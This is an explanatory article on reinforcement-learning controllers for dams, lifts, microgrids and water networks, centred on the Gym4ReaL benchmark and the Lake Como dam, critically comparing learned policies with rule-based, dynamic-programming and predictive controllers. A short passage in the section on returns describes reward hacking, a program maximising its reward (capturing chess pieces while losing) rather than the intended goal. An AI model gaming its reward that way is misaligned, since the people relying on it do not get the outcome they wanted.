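# Reinforcement learning for dams, lifts, microgrids and water networks: what simulated benchmarks show and where they mislead

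## What is a learned controller, and why is it trained in a simulator?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, defines it as the problem of learning behaviour "through trial-and-error interactions with a dynamic environment". A program takes an action, receives a number that scores the outcome, and over many repetitions comes to favour the actions that bring higher totals. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning are in games such as Go, chess and the Atari video games, but for decades researchers have also applied it to machinery that moves water, people and electricity. Typical problems are how much water to release from a dam, where to send a lift, when to charge the battery of a small local power grid (a microgrid), and which pumps to run in a town's water network.

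A controller is the device or program that makes such decisions, and its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. An engineer can write a policy by hand, but a learned controller gets its policy from training. For infrastructure, that training almost always takes place in a simulator, a computer model of the lake or the pipes.

### The control loop

A controller might, for example, operate a dam at the outlet of a lake. Each morning it receives an observation, a few numbers such as the lake level, the recent demand for water downstream and the date. It then chooses an action, the amount of water to release that day. Over the next 24 hours the lake gains water from the rivers and loses what the dam releases. The next morning the controller receives a new observation and a reward, a single number that scores the previous day.

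*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of simulated control tasks, models Lake Como in northern Italy in this way. The simulated lake covers 145.9 square kilometres, so if the rivers bring in 150 cubic metres per second and the dam releases 250, the level drops by about 6 centimetres in a day. The reward is a sum of penalties, for instance for unmet demand or for a level above the flood threshold. An episode is one complete run, here a year of daily releases.

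Operating a dam is difficult because each release affects how much water is available later. Generous releases in May meet farmers' needs that month but may leave the lake short in August, so the penalty can come months after the decisions that caused it. A controller that scored each day on its own would never link the August shortage to the May releases.

Machine learning researchers describe this loop as an agent acting on an environment and collecting rewards, while control engineers describe it as a controller acting on a plant and incurring costs. The mathematics is the same, and papers on dams and pumps mix the terms freely.

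### States, returns and discounting

The standard formal model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives the probability of each next state s′ and reward r when the controller takes action a in state s:

p(s′, r | s, a)

A state is "Markov" if it contains everything about the past that matters for the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this as a requirement on how the state is described. A lake's level alone does not meet the requirement, because future inflow also depends on how much snow lies in the mountains. In practice, designers add whatever they can measure, such as the date as a stand-in for the season, and accept that the description remains incomplete. A common remedy is to give the controller its last few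 observations as well as the newest one.

The goal is to maximise the return, the total reward from time t onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 all rewards count equally, which works only if the episode ends. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview of the field, gives a rule of thumb that a discount factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to looking about T steps ahead. Salaorni and colleagues trained their dam controller with γ = 0.995 and daily steps, a horizon of roughly 200 days. With γ = 0.9 the horizon would be about ten days, and if a policy drained the lake in May, the resulting losses in August would barely count in training. Their battery and pump controllers use γ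 = 0.99 with hourly steps, a horizon of about four days.

The return also has a recursive form, G_t = R_{t+1} + γG_{t+1}. The value of a state is therefore the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Most of the algorithms below are based on this relation.

The designer still has to choose the reward. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward the outcome they want and not their ideas of how to achieve it. Their example is a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and learns to capture them while losing the game. Murphy calls this reward hacking, where the program maximises the reward but the user does not get what they wanted. Infrastructure rewards have a simpler version of this problem because they add up several penalties, and somebody has to choose the weights. If the weight on flooding is too low, the policy that maximises the reward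 will accept floods.

### How three standard algorithms learn

Tabular Q-learning keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action. The entry is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here η is a small step size, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose a lift controller's entry for "go up" is −40, negative because it counts passengers' waiting. The lift goes up, the reward for that second is −5, and the best entry in the new state is −30. With γ = 1 the new estimate is −5 − 30 = −35, and with η = 0.1 the entry moves a tenth of the way there, from −40 to −39.5. After a great many such updates the table settles, and the policy is to choose the action with the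 highest entry. The algorithm must sometimes take other actions to learn what they are worth, so with probability ε it picks an action at random. In the lift task of Salaorni and colleagues, ε starts at 1, so every action is random at first, and falls to 0.05.

The table is also the weakness, because it grows rapidly as floors are added. Their lift serves four upper floors, and its possible positions, loads, queues and new arrivals combine into roughly 930,000 states. One more floor would multiply that number by about fifteen.

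DQN, short for deep Q-network, replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network that takes the observation and outputs one estimated value per action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced it for video games. The network can give a sensible estimate for a new state because it has been trained on similar ones. Each update moves the estimate towards the same target as in Q-learning, but DQN also stores past steps in a memory and trains on random samples from it. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) explains why this helps: mixing old and new steps breaks up the similarity between consecutive ones, and a rare experience can be used in more than one update. Both points matter for a water network, where one hour is much like the last and demand crises are uncommon. DQN must compare the values of all actions, so it suits a short list of choices, such as which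 pumps are on, but not a dam release that can take any value between zero and several hundred cubic metres per second.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, skips the detour through action values and adjusts the policy itself. The policy is a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions, or for a continuous action the centre and spread of a bell curve. PPO runs the current policy in the simulator for a while and then asks of each action whether things went better or worse than expected. The difference is the advantage, A. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. The risk is overreaction to a lucky batch, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with it by capping the gain from any one change. With ρ as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximises the average of

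min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

This ε is typically 0.2 and is unrelated to the ε that sets how often Q-learning acts at random. If an action had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well, raising the probability to 0.12 improves the training objective, but raising it further adds nothing. In the original experiments, Schulman and colleagues trained on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the cap and −0.39 without it, worse than acting at random.

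Murphy notes that for many common policy types, methods in this family provably reach at least a local optimum, while Q-learning with a neural network can diverge. But PPO learns from steps its current policy has just taken and then discards them, so it needs a steady supply of new experience. Q-learning and DQN can learn from anyone's experience, including, in principle, what a human operator has recorded in a logbook.

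### Controllers that need no trial and error

Utilities and lift companies had controllers long before any of this, and those are what a learned policy has to beat.

A rule-based controller is a fixed policy that people wrote, such as "start the pump when the tank falls below 5 metres and stop it at 8". It needs no reward function or training, and an operator can read it and predict what it will do. But it covers only the conditions its author included, so a rule based on tank levels alone won't shift pumping to use cheap electricity at night.

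Dynamic programming computes the best decisions backwards from the end. For the dam, one works out the best release for each possible lake level on the last day of the year. For the day before, the best release is the one that maximises that day's reward plus the value, already computed, of the level it leads to. Repeating this back to 1 January gives an optimal policy for every day and level. Formally, each step solves Bellman's equation:

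V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′)]

The method requires the probabilities in the model and a problem small enough to enumerate. With 100 lake levels, 50 possible releases and 365 days, there are about 1.8 million combinations, which a modern computer can check easily. Two connected reservoirs at the same resolution give about 9 billion, before any allowance for uncertain inflows. The method is called stochastic dynamic programming when the inflows are entered as probabilities, and deterministic when the true future inflows are entered instead. The deterministic version gives the perfect-foresight optimum, which no real operator can be expected to reach but which is a useful upper limit for comparison.

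Model predictive control (MPC) makes a new plan at every step. An MPC battery controller takes a forecast of the next 24 hours of demand, sunshine and prices, uses a model of the battery to compute the best 24 hourly actions, carries out the first, and repeats the process an hour later with a new forecast. The calculation includes the equipment's limits directly, so when those limits or the tariff change, an engineer can edit the model without retraining anything. But the model must be simple enough for an optimiser to solve in the time available, and errors in the forecasts carry over into the plans.

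Nearly all the computing for a learned policy happens during training. Salaorni and colleagues' dam policy is a network with two layers of 16 units, which a very cheap processor could evaluate in far less than a second.

Anyone who trains a dam controller in a simulator already has a model of the dam, so the usual argument for reinforcement learning, that nobody knows the model, fits infrastructure poorly. Murphy writes that dynamic programming finds the optimal policy when the model is known and the problem is small enough, and that learning methods are for the other cases. Learning in a simulator therefore needs a different justification, for instance that the model is too large or too irregular for other methods, or that it can be run forwards but not written in a form an optimiser accepts. Whether that holds has to be argued for each problem, and dynamic programming and MPC are the natural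 methods to compare against wherever they are feasible.

### Why nobody starts on the real dam

An algorithm that begins with random actions on a real lake would flood the shore one week and dry out the irrigation canals another, and it needs these failures to learn how bad they are. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues (2017) add in *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* that nobody knows beforehand how a given learning algorithm will behave, and that experiments on complex industrial systems are expensive. Several of them worked at Siemens, and they say that bringing new methods into real plants is often "a frustrating and tedious process". University groups rarely get access to the plants.

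Training these controllers on real systems would take centuries. Salaorni and colleagues trained their dam policy for 200,000 steps, which is 548 years at one decision a day. Their lift controllers were allowed up to 100,000 episodes, each covering an hour of the rush when people leave an office building. A real building with one such hour a day would take 274 years to provide all 100,000.

Extreme events such as hundred-year floods are too rare in real operation to train on, but a simulator can produce them as often as needed. In the water-network task, training draws a normal demand pattern with 60 percent probability, a stressful one with 35 percent and an extreme one with 5 percent, and the user can change these probabilities. How much the policy learns about emergencies therefore depends on this setting.

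A controller can also learn from records of past operation, without touching the equipment. Hein and colleagues report that industrial applications usually lean towards this approach. But the records come from experienced operators, who seldom make terrible decisions, so the data contain little about what happens when someone does.

A policy trained in a simulator can learn only what the simulator contains. The Lake Como model leaves out evaporation by default. In the lift model, passengers board instantly and the car needs no time to accelerate. Neither simplification is unreasonable, but a policy trained on them cannot learn that the real lake or lift differs, and it will exploit whatever the model permits. One safeguard is a safety filter, a separate check that replaces a proposed action when it would break a limit.

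### Gym4ReaL and its predecessors

Researchers need shared benchmarks to compare methods, and for a long time these were games and simulated robots. Hein and colleagues built the Industrial Benchmark to provide a task with the difficulties of industrial control. Its equations imitate those of tuning a gas or wind turbine. Part of the state is hidden, the measurements are noisy, and the operating cost of an action shows up only five to nine steps later. Settings that cut the running cost also wear out the machine. They state that the benchmark does not approximate any real system. *Controlgym*, a later library, offers 36 industrial control settings and ten problems governed by partial differential equations.

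Gym4ReaL, a benchmark suite from a group at the Politecnico di Milano, aims to be closer to real applications. Salaorni and colleagues argue that the popular benchmarks are idealised because they supply unlimited data, their rules never change and mistakes have no consequences. On a poster for the project, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues ask whether such benchmarks can be trusted for safety-critical control. The suite's six tasks are the dam, the lift, the microgrid, the water network, a robot arm that picks up small metal hinges and a program that trades euros against dollars.

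All six use the programming interface of Gymnasium, the standard library for such environments. A program calls one function to start an episode and another to submit an action, and the second returns the new observation and the reward. Any algorithm written for this interface will therefore run on any task whose action type it supports, which is how the same PPO method operates both a dam and a battery. The code is free to use and modify.

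The abstract states that standard algorithms "confirm their competitiveness against rule-based benchmarks". On the four infrastructure tasks, the learned controllers achieved higher average scores than every rule they were compared with. On the trading task, neither PPO nor DQN consistently beat the passive strategies of buying and holding or selling and holding. The abstract's claim covers only rule-based benchmarks, and none of the four infrastructure comparisons includes dynamic programming or MPC. According to the appendix, a strong score in the suite "does not necessarily guarantee equivalent performance in actual real-world deployments".

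In all four infrastructure tasks, the controller cannot influence some of what happens, such as rain, passenger arrivals, electricity prices or a town's demand for water. The tasks differ in most other respects.

| | Dam | Lift | Microgrid | Water network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1 day | 1 second | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Episode | 1 year | 1 hour | Until the data end or the battery wears out | 1 week |
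| Action | Continuous: water released | Discrete: up, down, or stop and open doors | Continuous: share of surplus or deficit handled by the battery | Discrete: which of two pumps run |
| Source of data | Lake Como records, 1946–2010 | Randomly generated arrivals | Italian household demand and market prices, modelled solar output | Synthetic demand, from a model fitted to US homes |
| Algorithm | PPO | Q-learning, SARSA (a close relative) | PPO | DQN |
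| Computing time per episode | 0.045 s | 0.035 s | 2.8 s | 72.9 s |

The simulation times in the last row affect how often a researcher can repeat the training. The dam takes 0.045 seconds per simulated year, so its policy's 548 years of experience take about 25 seconds, and a hundred training runs with different settings take about 40 minutes of simulation. One week in the water network takes more than a minute, and a hundred such weeks take two hours if they run one after another. The water network is slow because it runs on EPANET, the US Environmental Protection Agency's simulator of flow and pressure in pipes. Engineers use EPANET to test a planned scenario from start to finish, and it was not designed to pause every hour for a new instruction. Salaorni and colleagues also measured these times on an Apple laptop chip that their version of EPANET does not support directly, which may explain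 part of the delay. Their network is small, with 22 junctions and two tanks, and they expect larger ones to need much more powerful hardware.

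## Can a learned policy release water from a dam better than the methods already in use?

Lake Como has had a dam at its outlet since the 1940s. The Consorzio dell'Adda operates it and decides every day how much water to release into the river Adda. Farmers and hydropower companies downstream want a full lake in spring and large releases in summer. Residents of the town of Como want room in the lake before heavy rain, because their main square lies at the lowest point of the shore. Engineers have tested control methods on this lake for more than forty years, so a learned policy can be compared with many others.

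### The rule the operator already had

*The Management of Lake Como* (Guariso, Rinaldi and Soncini-Sessa, 1982) studied how the dam's operators ran it between 1946 and 1980. Inflow averages 160 cubic metres per second, with one peak in early summer from melting snow and another in autumn from rain. The part of the lake that the dam can regulate held about 250 million cubic metres, or about 18 days of average inflow, so the operator can store spring water for summer but cannot save water from a wet year for a dry one.

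The licence lets the operator choose the release while the lake is between 0.50 m below and 1.30 m above the zero of a shore gauge. At the top of that range, the operator must progressively open all the gates. Guariso and colleagues used the records to infer the rule the operator followed within the range. Near the bottom, the operator released just enough for irrigation. Higher up, the operator also took account of the power stations, and near the top increased the release steeply as the lake rose, to protect Como. The steepness of this increase changed with the season and was greatest when inflows were high. Releases simulated with this rule had a correlation of 0.96 with the real ones.

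They then optimised the rule, changing it only in ways the operator accepted. In their calculations, the tuned rule roughly halved the average duration of floods and the volume of farmers' water shortages without reducing electricity output. Guariso and colleagues report that the operator was consulting the new rule every day on a microcomputer by the time they published. The baseline for a learned policy at Lake Como is therefore a rule that specialists tuned in 1982, which sets the release from the date and the lake level.

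### How DamEnv models the lake

DamEnv, the dam task in Gym4ReaL, is built on a mass balance, which simply counts the water that enters and leaves:

new level = old level + 86,400 × (inflow − release) / 145,900,000

Flows are in cubic metres per second, 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, and the last number is the lake's surface area in square metres. If inflow exceeds release by 500 cubic metres per second for one day, the lake gains 43.2 million cubic metres and rises by 0.30 m. The simulator uses hourly steps instead, because the limits on release depend on the lake's level, which changes during the day.

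Each morning the policy receives the lake level, a moving average of past demand, and the sine and cosine of the date, which encode the season without a jump at New Year. It does not receive the inflow. The real operators cannot measure inflow directly either, since 37 tributaries feed the lake. But they can calculate it afterwards from the change in level and the water released, as *Hourly operation of a regulated lake via Model Predictive Control* (Cestari, Castelletti and Formentin, 2022) explains. The DamEnv policy receives only the current level, so it cannot do this calculation. It also gets no weather forecast, so it can learn that autumn is usually wet but cannot tell whether the current one is.

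The policy answers with one number, the release for the day. The simulator then forces that number into a permitted range:

- At or below −0.5 m, nothing may leave the lake.
- Between −0.5 m and 1.25 m, the release must be at least the legal minimum flow, 5 cubic metres per second by default, and at most what the open gates can pass.
- Above 1.25 m, the release is whatever the open gates can pass.

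At levels of −0.4 m and above, which is nearly the whole range, the open gates can release 33.37 × (l + 2.5)^2.015 cubic metres per second, where l is the level in metres. That is 149 at −0.4 m, 275 at the starting level of 0.35 m and 479 at 1.25 m. Below −0.4 m the capacity falls linearly to zero.

The reward is a weighted sum of five penalties.

| Term | Penalty for the day, before weighting |
|---|---|
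| Deficit | Demand minus the water released above the legal minimum, if positive |
| Overflow | 1 if the level passes the overflow threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Starving | 1 if the level falls below the lower threshold, otherwise 0 |
| Wasted water | Release minus demand, if positive |
| Clipping | Square of the difference between the release requested and the release that took place |

Two of these terms overlap. If demand is 150 and the legal minimum is 5, a release of 150 leaves a deficit of 5, and a release of 155 wastes 5. No release scores zero on both terms, and with equal weights every release between 150 and 155 gets the same total penalty.

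The units also differ widely. Deficit and waste are in cubic metres per second and can reach the hundreds, clipping is the square of such a number, and a day of flooding counts as 1. The user sets the weights that put these on a comparable scale. Salaorni and colleagues list their learning algorithm's settings in the appendix but not the weights.

### Why the policy has to prevent floods beforehand

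Above 1.25 m the minimum and maximum release follow the same formula. At 1.30 m, for example, the gates pass about 492 cubic metres per second whether the policy sets the release at 0 or 1,000. This reflects the licence, which also leaves the operator no choice above 1.25 m. The policy can therefore reduce a flood only by releasing water before the lake reaches that level.

Suppose a storm brings 900 cubic metres of water per second into the lake for three days, and the gates are fully open throughout. If the lake stands at 1.05 m when the storm begins, it passes the flood limit of 1.25 m on the first day and reaches 1.72 m by the end. If it starts at 0.35 m, it ends at 1.27 m and is above the limit for only a few hours.

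Making that space can lower the reward. To lower the lake by 70 cm over two weeks, the dam must release 84 cubic metres per second more than flows in. If the total release exceeds demand, which is likely outside the irrigation season, the wasted-water term deducts the excess from the reward every day. Before weighting, one day of releasing 84 cubic metres per second above demand lowers the reward as much as 84 days of flooding. A policy that sees no inflow and no forecast can only time this release by the calendar, so it must take the penalty in dry autumns as well as wet ones.

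The overflow term is also the same for a 1 cm flood and a 1 m flood. Depth affects the reward indirectly, because the gates pass more water when the lake is higher and the wasted-water term counts all of it, but the policy cannot change that once the flood has begun. An earlier dam task, in *Lifelong Hyper-Policy Optimization with Multiple Importance Sampling Regularization* (2021), squares the excess level, so the penalty for a 1 m flood is 10,000 times that for a 1 cm flood.

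There is precedent for counting flood days. Guariso and colleagues compared the peak and duration of every flood from 1946 to 1980, found a correlation of 0.97, and concluded that either measure would do. They chose days. But those floods happened under human operators, who presumably tried to limit both height and duration. The correlation may not hold under a program that gets no reward for lowering peaks.

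### PPO against four simple baselines

Salaorni and colleagues trained PPO on the first 52 years of records from 1946 to 2010 and tested it on the last 13. This is a sound split because the test years were not used in training. PPO had the highest average return over the 13 years, and its returns varied little from year to year.

The study compared the learned policy with four baselines. One releases a random amount every day, one always releases the midpoint of the permitted range, one always releases the maximum, and one releases an exponential moving average of past demand. None of them uses the lake level, although the operator's 1982 rule did and even a simple hand-written rule would.

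The clipping term also makes the comparison easier for PPO. When a baseline sets a release higher than the gates can pass, the simulator releases as much as possible and subtracts the square of the excess from the reward. On a real dam this would do no harm, because the gates would just be open. In DamEnv, an excess of 100 cubic metres per second incurs a penalty of 10,000 before weighting. PPO can learn to avoid the penalty, but a policy that always chooses the maximum release cannot, so the penalty may account for part of PPO's lead over that policy.

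Salaorni and colleagues also state that PPO avoids overflows much more effectively than the baselines, but the appendix they cite for details has a learning curve and no count of overflow days. The claim is hard to accept for the baseline that always releases the maximum. If the largest permitted action is at least what the gates can pass, this policy keeps the lake as low as physically possible every day, so no other policy can have fewer overflows. That baseline is terrible for the farmers, which is why PPO can still beat it on total score.

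The learning curve averages 13 year-long episodes, and there are also 13 test years. If these are the same years, the test is less independent than the split makes it appear. The policy was also trained with only one random seed, and another seed could have produced a different policy.

The most informative baseline would have been the dam operator's own releases. Anyone can reconstruct them for each day from the recorded levels and inflows, and Salaorni and colleagues note that they could be used for imitation learning, but did not score the releases with the DamEnv reward. That comparison would not have been entirely fair to the operator, who also had to produce electricity and limit how quickly the release changed, neither of which the reward covers. But it would have tested the learned policy against a method in use, which the published comparison does not.

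Conditions at Lake Como have changed since 2010. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (Zanutto, Ficchì and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ground under Como has sunk and the flood threshold has dropped from 1.24 m to 1.1 m. The required minimum flow has risen from 5 to 22 cubic metres per second, and usable storage has shrunk from 254 to 220 million cubic metres. DamEnv still defaults to a maximum level of 1.25 m and a minimum flow of 5 cubic metres per second.

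These changes matter a great deal because the reservoir is so small. The extra 17 cubic metres per second that must now stay in the river add up to 220 million cubic metres over 150 days, as much as the entire usable storage. A policy trained on the default settings would also treat a level of 1.2 m as safe, when the square is already under water at that level. A user can change the settings and retrain, since simulating all the training years takes less than a minute of computing, but the published scores are based on the default settings.

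### Fitted Q-iteration and dynamic programming

Researchers applied reinforcement learning to Lake Como long before Gym4ReaL. *Tree-based reinforcement learning for optimal water reservoir operation* (Castelletti, Galelli and colleagues, 2010) compared a method called fitted Q-iteration with stochastic dynamic programming, the established method for reservoirs. Marcello Restelli, who co-wrote that paper, later co-wrote Gym4ReaL.

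Fitted Q-iteration learns from a fixed set of experiences, each recording one day's state, the release, the resulting reward and the next day's state. The algorithm first fits a function that predicts the immediate reward from the state and the release. It then gives every experience a new target, the reward plus the best value that the first function predicts for the next day, and fits a second function to those targets. Each further round extends the estimates one day further ahead, and the process continues until they stop changing. Castelletti and colleagues fitted the functions with a collection of decision trees, which split the data by tests such as whether the level is above 0.8 m and average the cases in each branch. The experiences they used included both historical observations and simulated ones.

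Fitted Q-iteration can use fewer grid points than dynamic programming because its trees interpolate between cases. In dynamic programming, the number of grid points multiplies with each quantity the designer adds, such as snow depth. Castelletti and colleagues found that fitted Q-iteration needed only a very coarse grid to match a policy for which stochastic dynamic programming needed a dense one.

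The two methods performed equally well, so for a single lake this saves only computation. A modern computer can easily handle the dense grid. The saving becomes valuable when a river has several reservoirs or when the policy should respond to more than the date and the water level.

Studies of other reservoirs have reported that learned policies outperformed other methods. According to *Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024), Lee and Labadie found in 2007 that Q-learning outperformed two kinds of stochastic dynamic programming on a pair of reservoirs in South Korea. *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal hydropower reservoir operation* (Xu, Meng and Guo, 2021) reports that a neural network policy generated markedly more hydropower than dynamic programming, stochastic dynamic programming and a decision tree.

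When a learned policy beats dynamic programming, the dynamic program must have used different inflows from those in the test or a rougher description of the reservoir, because no policy can beat the perfect-foresight optimum on its own objective. The learned policy may still be the better choice for a real operator, who does not know the future either, but the size of its advantage depends on how well the dynamic program was set up.

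Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi trained four neural network algorithms to operate Folsom Reservoir in California, which supplies water and protects Sacramento from floods. Those in the TD3 and SAC families met the demands reliably. However, the simulation moves in monthly steps, and a flood can begin and end within one step. *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that its policies outperformed existing baselines in a simulator built from Indian data, with the Bansagar dam as a hoped-for deployment site. The paper used five random seeds for training and reported the best one.

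### Model predictive control and the perfect-foresight optimum

Cestari and colleagues applied model predictive control to Lake Como. Every hour, their controller makes a new plan for the next 24 hours that minimises a weighted sum of flood excess and unmet demand without letting the lake fall below −0.2 m, the level at which boats begin to have trouble at the piers. They simulated the year 2000 and compared the result with the perfect-foresight optimum.

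| Year 2000 | Model predictive control | Perfect-foresight optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Hours above the flood threshold of 1.1 m | 744 | 624 |
| Highest level | 2.178 m | 2.187 m |
| Typical (root-mean-square) demand error | 53.2 m³/s | 15.1 m³/s |
| Total shortfall against demand | 474 million m³ | 222 million m³ |
| Hours below −0.2 m | 0 | 624 |

The two are close on flooding, with 31 flood days against 26. Even the optimal policy, which knew the whole year in advance, did not lower the peak, which suggests that the dam had little influence over a flood of that size. At 2.18 m the gates release about 750 cubic metres per second, and after that the lake falls as quickly as the river allows.

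The gap on irrigation is large because a controller that plans only 24 hours ahead does not save water in March for July. The perfect-foresight solution kept the lake much higher in the first three months and used the stored water in summer. A learned policy could in principle do better than short-range planning. PPO in DamEnv was trained with a horizon of about 200 days, so the value of a full lake in summer can influence a release in spring. The published scores don't show whether it did better, because the DamEnv study includes neither of the controllers in this table.

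The optimum is an upper limit only for the objective used to compute it. Cestari and colleagues set the weights at 0.4 for floods, 0.6 for demand and zero for low levels, so the optimal solution left the lake below −0.2 m for 26 days. The predictive controller received the true inflow for the next 24 hours instead of a forecast, an advantage no real controller has.

*Scenario-based model predictive control of water reservoir systems* (Cestari, Castelletti and Formentin, 2023) removed that advantage. At each step, its controller generates 380 possible inflows for the next day from past data and chooses the release that does best on average across them. Under this controller, the lake never fell below the low-water limit in the first three months of 2000, a dry period. The lake was below the limit for 1,316 of 2,160 hours under a controller that planned with the historical average inflow, and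 for 41 hours under one that knew the true inflow. All three controllers left demand unmet for about the same number of hours.

The new controller also ran on 50 artificial inflow sequences and did better on average, but not every time. The same forecasting model produced these sequences and the controller's scenarios, which gave the controller an advantage. There were no floods in those three months, so the experiment did not test how the controller handles them, which is the harder half of the operator's job.

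Cestari and colleagues (2022) found that a version of their controller that receives new data once a day performed comparably to the hourly one, as long as inflow follows a regular pattern within the day. DamEnv's daily decisions are therefore probably not a serious handicap.

### Several objectives and no agreed weights

Researchers chose all the weights in these studies. How many flood days in Como are worth one dry week for the farmers is a political question, but researchers who use a single reward have to answer it before training starts. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) use a reservoir to illustrate the problem in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The engineer sets some weights, trains a policy, dislikes the result, and repeats this with new weights until a policy is acceptable, without knowing what else was possible. Doubling a weight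 does not double the result, either. Hayes and colleagues think the decision belongs to the people affected, or to their government, who can only make it if they see the alternatives.

A multi-objective method produces a set of policies called the Pareto front, which contains every policy it finds that no other dominates. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. *Tree-based fitted Q-iteration for multi-objective Markov decision processes* (Pianosi, Castelletti and Restelli, 2013) extends fitted Q-iteration so that one training run yields policies for every combination of weights on the objectives.

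Researchers usually compare such sets by their hypervolume. Suppose the worst acceptable outcome is 10 flood days a year and a water deficit of 100 units. Policy A has 4 flood days and a deficit of 60, so it improves on the worst case by 6 days and 40 units and covers a rectangle of 6 × 40 = 240. Policy B has 8 flood days and a deficit of 20, so it covers 2 × 80 = 160. The rectangles overlap by 80, so the hypervolume of the two policies together is 320. If a method also finds policy C, with 6 flood days and a deficit of 30, the hypervolume rises to 380.

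The score rises by 19 percent, although A and B are no better than before and no policy has 19 percent fewer floods. The score also depends on the choice of worst case. It is useful for ranking methods on one problem, but it doesn't measure the benefit to an operator.

### Evolved policies and the value of forecasts

The water field's own method for this problem is evolutionary multi-objective direct policy search (EMODPS). The designer writes the policy as a formula with a few dozen adjustable numbers, for example a sum of bell-shaped functions of the date and the lake level. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random sets of these numbers and simulates each set over the whole record to get a total for each objective. It discards a set if another does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. It then combines and alters the remaining sets to make new ones, and repeats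 the process many thousands of times. Unlike PPO or Q-learning, it does not estimate how each day's release affected the result.

Zanutto and colleagues used EMODPS to measure how much forecasts help on today's Lake Como, with its lower flood threshold and higher minimum flow. The objectives were to reduce flood days, water deficit and days with the lake below −0.2 m. The simplest policies used the date and the lake level, much like the policy in DamEnv. Others could also use inflow forecasts, and the algorithm chose which forecast to use and how many days of it to add up while it optimized the release rule.

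The forecast-informed policies had 18 percent more hypervolume than those without forecasts, and 6 percent more than policies from an older procedure that picks the forecast before designing the policy. The algorithm consistently selected a local three-day forecast over European forecasts that reach weeks or months ahead. When Zanutto and colleagues supplied perfect forecasts, it selected a horizon of 20 to 25 days. Real long-range forecasts are evidently not yet accurate enough to be more useful than the three-day one.

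In the simulations, a policy with reliable forecasts of high inflow could keep the lake closer to the flood limit in spring and still lower it in time, which left more water for farmers in summer. The benefit was clearest for policies that allowed fewer than 5.5 flood days a year. DamEnv leaves out these forecasts.

Forecast errors also harm an evolved policy less than they harm model predictive control. The European forecasts for this region are consistently too dry. A predictive controller puts the forecast straight into the mass balance, so it plans for too little water. An evolved policy adjusts its response to the uncorrected forecast, so a steady bias does little harm.

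The 18 percent may be somewhat too high, because Zanutto and colleagues optimised and scored the policies on the same years, 1999 to 2018. All the policies had this advantage, but those with forecasts had 55 adjustable parameters and the basic ones had 36, so the forecast policies had somewhat more room to fit the particular storms of those 20 years. The effect may be small with so few parameters and more than 7,000 days of data, but only a test on other years would show how small. Such a test was possible for the policies that use just the three-day forecast, as both the forecasts and the lake records run to 2022.

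The three-day forecasts exist only from 2014, so the researchers generated artificial ones with similar errors for the earlier years. Short forecast archives are a general problem. Politecnico di Milano's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations using short-medium-long range forecast products*, an outline for a student thesis, notes that the newest AI-enhanced forecasts are accurate up to ten days ahead but lack the long records needed to check a policy over decades. For testing a policy, DamEnv's data split, which keeps 13 years untouched, is better practice than the stronger study's approach.

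### The Nile benchmark

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) directly compares EMODPS with current multi-objective reinforcement learning on a different river, the Nile. It models four dams: the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Roseires and Sennar in Sudan, and the High Aswan Dam in Egypt. Every month for 20 years, the policy receives the month and the four storage volumes, then sets the share of water to release from each dam. The four objectives are the irrigation deficits of Egypt and of Sudan, the water level at Aswan, and Ethiopia's hydropower.

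The researchers ran three learning algorithms that can handle continuous releases and more than two objectives, with five seeds each. EMODPS had the largest hypervolume. The best learner, GPI-LS, reached 68 percent of it, PCN 10 percent and CapQL 1 percent. (The paper's text gives 10 to 11 percent for both PCN and CapQL, but the hypervolumes in its results table work out at 10 and 1.) EMODPS also offered more choice, with an average of 327 policies against 41 for GPI-LS. When the researchers pooled the policies from all five seeds, the GPI-LS and PCN sets grew considerably, which means that each run had explored only part of the possibilities.

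The training budgets were not equal. Each learner had 200,000 simulated months, or 833 runs of the 20-year episode. EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations. If each one simulates the full 20 years, as is normal for the method, that is 4.8 million months, 24 times as many. Osika and colleagues set both budgets by when the results stopped improving, so more training might not have helped the learners. They attribute the learners' early plateau to poor exploration.

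Giving every method the same amount of simulated experience would not necessarily be fairer, because simulating a month on a river takes very little computation, and a method that can use millions of those months has a real advantage. On Lake Como, Zanutto and colleagues gave each optimisation 2 million evaluations of 20 years, or 40 million simulated years. PPO in DamEnv had 548 simulated years. Comparing the two methods on the same lake would show whether PPO needs only that much experience or stopped training too early.

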